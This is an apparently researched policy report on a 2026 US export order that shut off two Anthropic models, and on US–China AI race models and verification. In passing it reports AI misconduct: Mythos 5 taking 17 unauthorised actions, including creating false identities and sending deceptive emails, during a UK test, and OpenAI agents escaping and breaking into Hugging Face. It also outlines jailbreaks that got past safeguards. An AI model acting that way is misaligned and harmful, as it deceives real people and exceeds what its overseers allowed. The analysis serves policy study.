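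The same rule applied to Anthropic's own staff. Letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco use the model counted as a deemed export to that engineer's home country. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that such a ban locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or permanent residents.

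### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement starts immediately, without public notice or comment. Officials had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls a ban on every foreign national unprecedented in breadth. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

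*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this section before. The second is a BIS rule that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item.

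Neither ground fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule concerns a list of hostile countries, but Lutnick applied it to users from Canada and Britain. The 2018 Act sets out a process of public notice and consultation between departments for identifying emerging technologies. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process.

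More basically, using a model remotely may not be an export at all. Even a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the user never sees them or the code. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. BIS similarly broke with its past advice in November, when it began to control chip rentals.

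The government could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs, yet BIS does not treat giving a foreigner the object code as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. This would justify controlling those answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could.

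No court resolved these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other laws. It called Fable 5 "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), though the model had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown. Legion dropped the case once access returned, its lawyers reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules had also ended without a final ruling, after the government changed the rules.

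### How serious was the flaw?

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was the risk that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Sacks said the Amazon researchers' technique could make a cyberweapon work. Anonymous officials also said a China-linked group might use the technique to reach Mythos 5's abilities, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats that report as unconfirmed.

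Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, its own older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write the code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable models.

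Fable 5's safeguards had blocked such an ordinary task because Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless. With this margin, a trick that gets slightly past the classifiers still doesn't reach the dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had got only as far as the margin. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

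Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong interest in the results, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported its position. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a researcher who had reviewed the findings said the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed the risks itself, but the government published no evidence that the flaw gave attackers anything new. If a Chinese model could already do everything in the demonstration, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not deny them that ability.

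The government had grounds for concern. Someone had got past the safeguards within three days of launch, and a foreign intelligence service with more time might have found a way around more of them. On 12 June officials could not be sure how far the technique extended. That uncertainty could justify urgent testing, or even a short suspension of Fable 5, but it is a weaker reason for cutting off Mythos 5, which only vetted defenders could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass.

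Many people suspected that the order was politically motivated. Earlier that year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also celebrated the order. The suspicion is reasonable, but within two weeks the government had also asked Anthropic's main competitor to limit a release.

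### The conditions for lifting the order

On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* that he also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government had apparently concluded by then that foreign nationality alone did not make a user dangerous.

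Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

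Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. However, it interrupts more harmless coding work, because Fable 5 passes any blocked request to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that finding applied to the old safeguards, the case for the shutdown looks even weaker.

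The two sides had argued partly because there was no accepted scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four measures: how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on added ability.

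### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished rules

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, but only about 20 companies could use it. According to Quartz (2026), two White House offices had asked for a limited release so that the government could test the model first. Officials approved each customer individually. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and had not expected such tight limits.

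No law required OpenAI to agree to the arrangement. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* called it a short-term step towards a wider release and said that government approval of this kind should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

Kessler later told Congress why a company might cooperate with a voluntary process. He said developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate. Trump's executive order had ruled out compulsory licensing, but the threat of another letter could have a similar effect.

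On 4 August the White House presented its framework for reviewing models to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people familiar with the meeting, who are quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

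The framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, though officials had not clearly defined either condition. A developer may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's staff have limited use of it. This limit could matter a great deal because companies often use new models internally for weeks before anyone outside sees them.

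Secrecy is partly justified, because a published test of hacking ability would show attackers what to look for and help developers train models to pass. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, by what standard and how a company can object. Unless it publishes those rules, outsiders must rely on what developers and officials choose to disclose about reviews since August. Smaller developers fear that customers will come to prefer models with government approval, which open-weight developers may be unable to get. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill to put the reviews under a civilian agency that Congress and the public could question.

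### Defenders and allies

Defenders lost their newest tool for at least two weeks. American organisations began to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of Glasswing's foreign partners when the order ended. The loss was smaller than some critics implied, because the order did not restrict Anthropic's older models. Defenders lost only the improvement from those models to Mythos 5, and nobody has estimated how many flaws went unrepaired as a result.

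The damage to allies' trust may last longer. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called the US power to cut off access a "kill switch". Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order was not aimed at Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost access too. But a hospital in Lyon that depends on an American model would still have to plan for losing access, whatever the motive.

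Few allies can replace American models with their own. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers where they can, and keep open-weight models in reserve.

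### Did customers turn to Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the shutdown pushed the world towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available across all borders. A Japanese developer, Sakana, promoted a new model as free from the risk of export controls. These announcements show what sellers thought would appeal to customers, but not how customers responded. Zhipu must also have trained GLM-5.2 before it could have known about the order.

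Their usage figures do not show a shift in June either. Chinese open-weight models' share of OpenRouter traffic began rising in late 2024, long before the order, and the 61% figure for 2026 doesn't separate the weeks before 12 June from the weeks after. Low prices and better models could account for the growth. A fair test would compare weekly use by Anthropic's foreign customers with weekly use by foreign customers of American developers that received no such order.

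Still, strict controls have encouraged foreign alternatives before. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, says examples include night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. He also warns that loose controls let technology leak to China and Russia, and thinks neither approach is clearly better. An 18-day interruption is probably too short for a foreign industry to develop in response. Lutnick's right to repeat it matters more, because a buyer choosing a supplier for several years must consider it.

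Governments also restrict AI in the opposite direction, by banning their own people from using foreign models. In early 2025 Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, and Australia barred it from government devices, because both worried about data going to a Chinese company. Such bans can protect that data, but the developer keeps its chips, researchers and finished models. DeepSeek lost some users but kept building better models. A ban on the chatbot also can't recall the published weights, although someone who runs those on a private computer sends DeepSeek no data.

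### What the 18 days achieved

Anthropic had refused officials' request to withdraw Fable 5, but it obeyed the order within hours. Defying the order would have exposed it to criminal penalties while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI, which had seen what happened to Anthropic, complied two weeks later with a request alone.

The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 already had the ability shown in the Amazon demonstration, so Chinese developers didn't need to wait for it. The order could have kept Mythos 5's rarer skills from foreign spies for a few weeks, but only if the spies could otherwise have got past Anthropic's vetting or found a much wider flaw in Fable 5. By August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which matched the earlier Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test of browser exploits.

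The time during the shutdown was most useful for improving safeguards and agreeing on earlier government access to future models. Anthropic and the government might have done both without a shutdown, though Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model suggests that it would have moved more slowly. Officials did not use the time to write public rules.

Nobody has identified an attack that the order prevented. The order was meant to reduce misuse and military use by rivals, and it did not address accidents. In July the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test and turned off key safeguards. The model took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. A licence rule for foreigners would not stop a model from behaving this way for an authorised American user.

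Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost. Its users still face a lesser problem when the new classifier interrupts harmless work. The order may also have made companies less willing to report flaws, since Amazon's researchers found a weakness in a business partner's product and within days the government had shut that product down worldwide.

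## Why a rival state changes the problem: a worked model and the US–China talks

In June 2026 a letter from the US commerce secretary made Anthropic switch off two AI models within hours. US officials have no such power over Chinese developers, so the result of restraining American developers depends partly on whether Chinese ones also hold back, and on how soon Americans would find out if they did not. Researchers have studied this kind of competition with mathematical models in which each competitor decides how much speed to give up for safety.

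### What the race models show

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

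The authors then looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. When no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, each of n teams chooses

s = μ / (en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether.

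Information has a less obvious effect. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| What the teams know | Risk if μ = 2 and e = 1 | Risk if μ = 1 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to stay in the race. When both teams' abilities are public, the danger comes instead from close races, because the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A larger lead should make the leader more careful, but this has been only partly true of American developers, who have used most of their lead over China to build more capable models.

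This first model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed both assumptions for a race between two states. If k is a state's ability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

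The factor m, called decisiveness, measures how much a small lead matters. At m = 0 each state is equally likely to win, while at very high values of m the state slightly ahead almost always wins. Risk generally rises with m, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances more. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and more recklessly when they learn they are close. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

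Much of the American argument about China is over the value of m. People who think a few months' lead in AI would decide military power assume m is high. Bauschard doubts that such a lead would be decisive and assumes a lower value.

The risk also rises if the loser of the race can cause an accident. Each state's own precautions then do less to reduce the total danger, so both states take fewer. This version of the model fits AI better, because a developer a few months behind the leader could cause much the same accident.

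Emery-Xu, Park and Trager illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed that it had fallen far behind. The United States sped up its own programme, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Such cases can't test the theory, because Emery-Xu, Park and Trager chose them to fit it and nobody can measure m.

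Neither of these models lets the competitors make promises. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied what happens when they can. Each competitor works either safely, at normal speed and some cost, or unsafely, at a higher speed v. A reckless winner loses everything with probability p. Competitors tend to copy whoever does well, which produces three zones:

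- If p is below 1 − 1/v, everyone is better off working fast.
- If p is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), everyone would be better off working safely, but competition makes them work fast.
- If p is higher still, competitors work safely without any rule.

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the middle zone runs from a 33% risk to a 78% risk. Two competitors may promise each other to work safely, and whoever breaks the promise is slowed down as a penalty. Either the other competitor imposes the penalty, losing some speed itself, or an outside institution does. Competitors who make no promise face no penalty. In the simulations, this arrangement greatly reduced unsafe work in the middle zone and left competitors free to work fast where the risk was low. Some cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher equally.

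These results apply more easily to companies than to states. In this model, a disaster wipes out only the reckless party's winnings, whereas an AI accident could harm everyone. The model also assumes that someone notices a breach and can slow down the party that committed it. A court or an industry body might do that to a company, but no institution can do it to China or the United States.

Hostility between the competitors matters in other models too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding when to use a risky technology. The state that is behind uses the technology before catching up only if that state is fairly capable and the two are highly hostile to each other.

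### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers, since nobody has measured the risk of an AI disaster or how quickly delay reduces it. Suppose a leading developer that spends s extra months on safety has an accident risk of

r = 0.4 × exp(−s/6)

Without any delay the risk is 40%, and it halves roughly every four months. The rival has a 30% risk if it doesn't delay, a little lower because it comes second and can copy some precautions. If both delay under an agreement, each follows the formula. Either accident harms everyone, so the joint risk is

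1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

| What the two developers do | Leader's risk | Rival's risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delays | 40% | 30% | 58% |
| The leader spends a 3-month lead on safety | 24% | 30% | 47% |
| The leader spends a 9-month lead on safety | 9% | 30% | 36% |
| Both delay 12 months | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| The leader delays 12 months and the rival cheats | 5% | 30% | 34%, and the rival is first |

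In this model, a lead reduces the risk of an accident only if the leader uses it for safety work. Otherwise, the joint risk is 58% whether the lead is three months or nine. Even if the leader spent years on safety, the joint risk could not fall below 30%, because the rival's risk would remain, and only a delay by the rival can reduce that.

An agreement is safer if the rival keeps it, but a rival that cheats also gets there first. Let W be the extra loss from that, measured so that an accident costs 1, and let q be the chance of cheating. Agreeing beats relying on a 3-month lead if

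(1 − q) × 0.105 + q × (0.338 + W) < 0.470

which gives

q < 0.365 / (0.233 + W)

When the rival is a trusted peer, such as another American laboratory under the same laws, the public loses little if it comes first, so W is close to 0. The right-hand side is then above 1, and the agreement is better even if the peer is certain to cheat, though antitrust law may still forbid it. When the rival is a state whose victory would be as bad as an accident, W is 1, and the agreement is better only if the chance of cheating is below about 30%.

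The chance that the rival cheats depends on how much it values being first compared with avoiding an accident. Cheating raises its own risk of an accident by 23 percentage points, from 11% to 34%. If it values being first at more than 23% of the harm it would suffer from an accident, it gains by cheating unless something else deters it. Two governments that each dread the other's victory probably value their own quite highly, so without some way to detect cheating, an estimate below 30% would be optimistic.

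A longer lead gives the leader a better alternative to an agreement, since spending nine months on safety already reduces the joint risk to 36%. With W at 1, the leader should then accept an agreement only if the chance of cheating is below 21%. But a longer lead also gives the leader time to respond to cheating. Suppose the rival is nine months behind and the leader discovers cheating after three. The leader has already spent three months on safety, and it can spend the remaining six the same way and still finish first. The risk is then 36%, the same as without an agreement. If the rival keeps its word, the risk is 11%. The leader loses nothing by agreeing, provided it can detect cheating before its lead runs out and restart work at once.

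The agreement looks better if the leader would not have used its lead for safety. The leader should then compare the agreement with a 58% risk instead of 47%, and could accept up to a 39% chance of cheating with W at 1. The agreement looks worse if safety work pays off slowly. Replacing the 6 in the formula with 24 reduces the acceptable chance of cheating with a 3-month lead from 30% to 12%, because even a year's delay would then prevent few accidents.

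The example leaves out the benefits people lose while waiting for better AI, the harm from criminals, and any third developer that doesn't sign the agreement. It also assumes that the leader keeps the agreement, but a Chinese planner would have no reason to expect this.

### China's own rules and its developers' record

China can make its developers wait. Since August 2023 it has required companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. The US order of June 2026, by contrast, only invites developers to submit their models for review.

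The Chinese rules mostly address dangers other than those in the worked example. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, including forbidden political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally for research without a review under those rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that a draft Chinese AI law used training compute to select models for extra scrutiny, which would come closer to what an agreement on frontier AI needs.

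Chinese developers have made pledges much like those of American developers. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed a domestic set in December 2024 covering safety testing, data security and research on frontier risks. Neither set carries a legal penalty.

Tests of the models' safeguards have been less encouraging. In 2025 CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The safeguards of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also did poorly in tests in 2026. The testers were mainly American officials and Anthropic, a competitor, but British officials also took part in the Kimi K3 tests.

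These results concern misuse by customers, however, and provide little evidence about whether a Chinese laboratory is more likely to lose control of a model. The best-documented accidents of that kind, including the break-in at Hugging Face, involved American models. American laboratories also disclose more, so the absence of reported Chinese accidents is weak evidence that none has happened. There is no good basis for assuming that either country has a higher accident risk.

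### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their published accounts. The commitment required little of either country, because the United States had already adopted the policy and neither had announced plans to do otherwise. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. The statement still showed that the two governments could agree in writing on a limit to the military use of AI.

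The United States and China took up the subject again under President Trump, at a summit in Washington in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The fact sheet announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and an agreement to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the Chinese government also announced the channel, in a one-page statement with few details.

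Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, while Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Trump put the American lead at a year or more, about twice the Institute for Progress's estimate, and gave it as a reason not to share technology. With the worked example's numbers, a leading state that refuses to slow down has more to gain from an agreement than a careful one, because it is not using its lead to prevent accidents.

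Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had announced what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

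The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a more specific account on television the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Press reports of this agreement are based on his interview. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, and they would still have to decide which operations count as major, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

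| Date | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' published accounts |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | White House fact sheet; Chinese statement |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet; Chinese statement |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks to reporters |
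| November 2026 | A human takes part in any major military operation | Bessent's television interview |

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The US and Chinese governments could therefore agree on a written statement when they wanted to, but they produced nothing comparable on AI. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but if a promise is known only from an interview, either government could later deny it or interpret it as it liked.

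The incident channel is probably the most useful of these steps. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack. Both countries would benefit from a quick, honest warning, so the channel can work without inspections. But it deals with accidents after they start. None of the commitments requires either country to delay a model, test it or limit its training, so none produces the 11% outcome in the worked example.

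### What inspectors could check now

An agreement to delay training would need a way to catch cheating before the lead runs out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that two determined governments could begin with physical inspections at once. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They would track chips rather than search for secret buildings, because few factories make the chips and developers are learning to split one training run among many sites.

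Counting chips does not show what they are used for. One simple remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a small group, of perhaps 128, could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions, which involves sending short texts, but not for training efficiently across many groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, along with physical access. Inspectors could also rerun part of a company's declared work to check that it matched the records, but both countries would have to trust the computers used for the check.

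Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could disconnect their chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. This would be much easier to check than a ban on training alone, but it would also stop people from using existing models.

More discreet methods are further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposals and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator isn't trying to disguise it. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. A secure meter inside each chip would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had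 started in 2026, such meters would be in general use between about 2031 and 2034.

Even a finished meter would have to satisfy two governments that suspect each other. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small security processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that reveals or resists tampering. If China and the United States could not agree on one design, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock unless the two gave matching results. Independent inspectors would also pull finished devices at random for close examination. If they examined one in every 1,000, the chance of finding at least one of n tampered devices would be

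1 − 0.999ⁿ

That gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices but only about 10% for a batch of 100. Sampling could therefore work well against a secret training run, which would need many tampered devices, but less well against somebody trying to steal a powerful model, who might need only one.

The suspicion can last a long time. American academics suspected the NSA of hiding a weakness in the DES cipher until the early 1990s, and Chinese engineers would distrust an American security processor at least as much.

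Undeclared chips may be an even greater obstacle. Inspectors need a reliable starting count, but the uncertainty about how many chips smugglers took to China in 2024 alone is several times the number a frontier training run needs, so inspectors could miss enough chips for a whole run. Some chips may be in military data centres, which neither country is likely to open to inspectors. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as those that smaller states accept for nuclear technology. They add that cyber weapons are especially hard to inspect, because an inspector who sees one can help defend against it.

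A limit on training also has to be in place before the dangerous model exists. As Barnett notes, a government that deletes a model can't prove that no copies remain, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. The restrictions would also have to cover some research, since better algorithms could let a small, unmonitored group of chips train a model that once needed a large group. Inspectors could interview researchers, but a government could keep a programme secret from them too.

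Whistleblowers could help with all these problems, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, but they may not come forward in time. The first senior defector from the Soviet germ-weapons programme reached Britain 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI agreement that relies on a six-month lead would need a way to uncover cheating within a few months. Inspections of known data centres might be quick enough, but nobody has shown that any method could find hidden ones that fast.

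### Do chip controls help or hurt a deal?

Supporters can argue that chip controls make an agreement with China easier to reach and to check. Belfield proposes using them in a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get help with civilian nuclear power. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the best chips. Scher and Thiergart add that controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. Controls may also lengthen the American lead. In the worked example, a longer lead makes an agreement safer because it gives inspectors more time to catch a cheat.

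Chip controls resemble the punishment in Han and colleagues' model, since they slow the other side while somewhat hurting the side that imposes them. But in that model, the penalty falls only on those who break a promise. The United States restricts China's access to chips whether or not China promises anything, so China can't earn relief by behaving more safely. Trump also set no safety condition when he approved H200 sales.

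Critics argue that the controls damage the trust and access an agreement needs. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo such measures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts outside China also thought the new restrictions would test the two countries' fragile truce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that the two sides might prefer to start with farm trade, which is easier than AI or chips.

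The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide smuggled chips, since owning them is evidence of a crime, and inspectors would find these chips the hardest to count. Rented chips in Malaysia are easier to monitor because they sit in commercial data centres that keep customer records. If the November rule pushes Chinese developers from rented chips to smuggled ones, it could make a later agreement harder to verify even as it lengthens the American lead. China's own chip factories would add another supply that the United States could not monitor without China's consent.

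An offer of chips is also worth less if China doesn't want them. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own supply. That supports Graylin and Rosenwasser's view that Washington has less leverage than it thinks. But Chinese developers are still short of computing power, so a dependable supply of better chips might tempt Beijing more than a few older ones that Washington could cut off again.

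*The IAEA Solution*, another formal model of technology races, suggests that the leader could instead share other discoveries with the state that is behind if that state gives up one kind of technology, on terms that both find worth keeping. Medical or energy research might serve that purpose without helping China's military much. Trump's stated policy leaves little room for such an exchange, since he said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

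The talks so far support neither side strongly. The controls did not prevent the September or November meetings, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety three days after the new rule. The controls have not visibly led to a concession on safety either, but no public record shows that the United States has offered to relax them in exchange for one. Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, concluded that Washington wanted to manage AI's risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Under that arrangement, China would have to accept inspections and remain behind, which is a poor bargain unless it fears an accident more than American dominance. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
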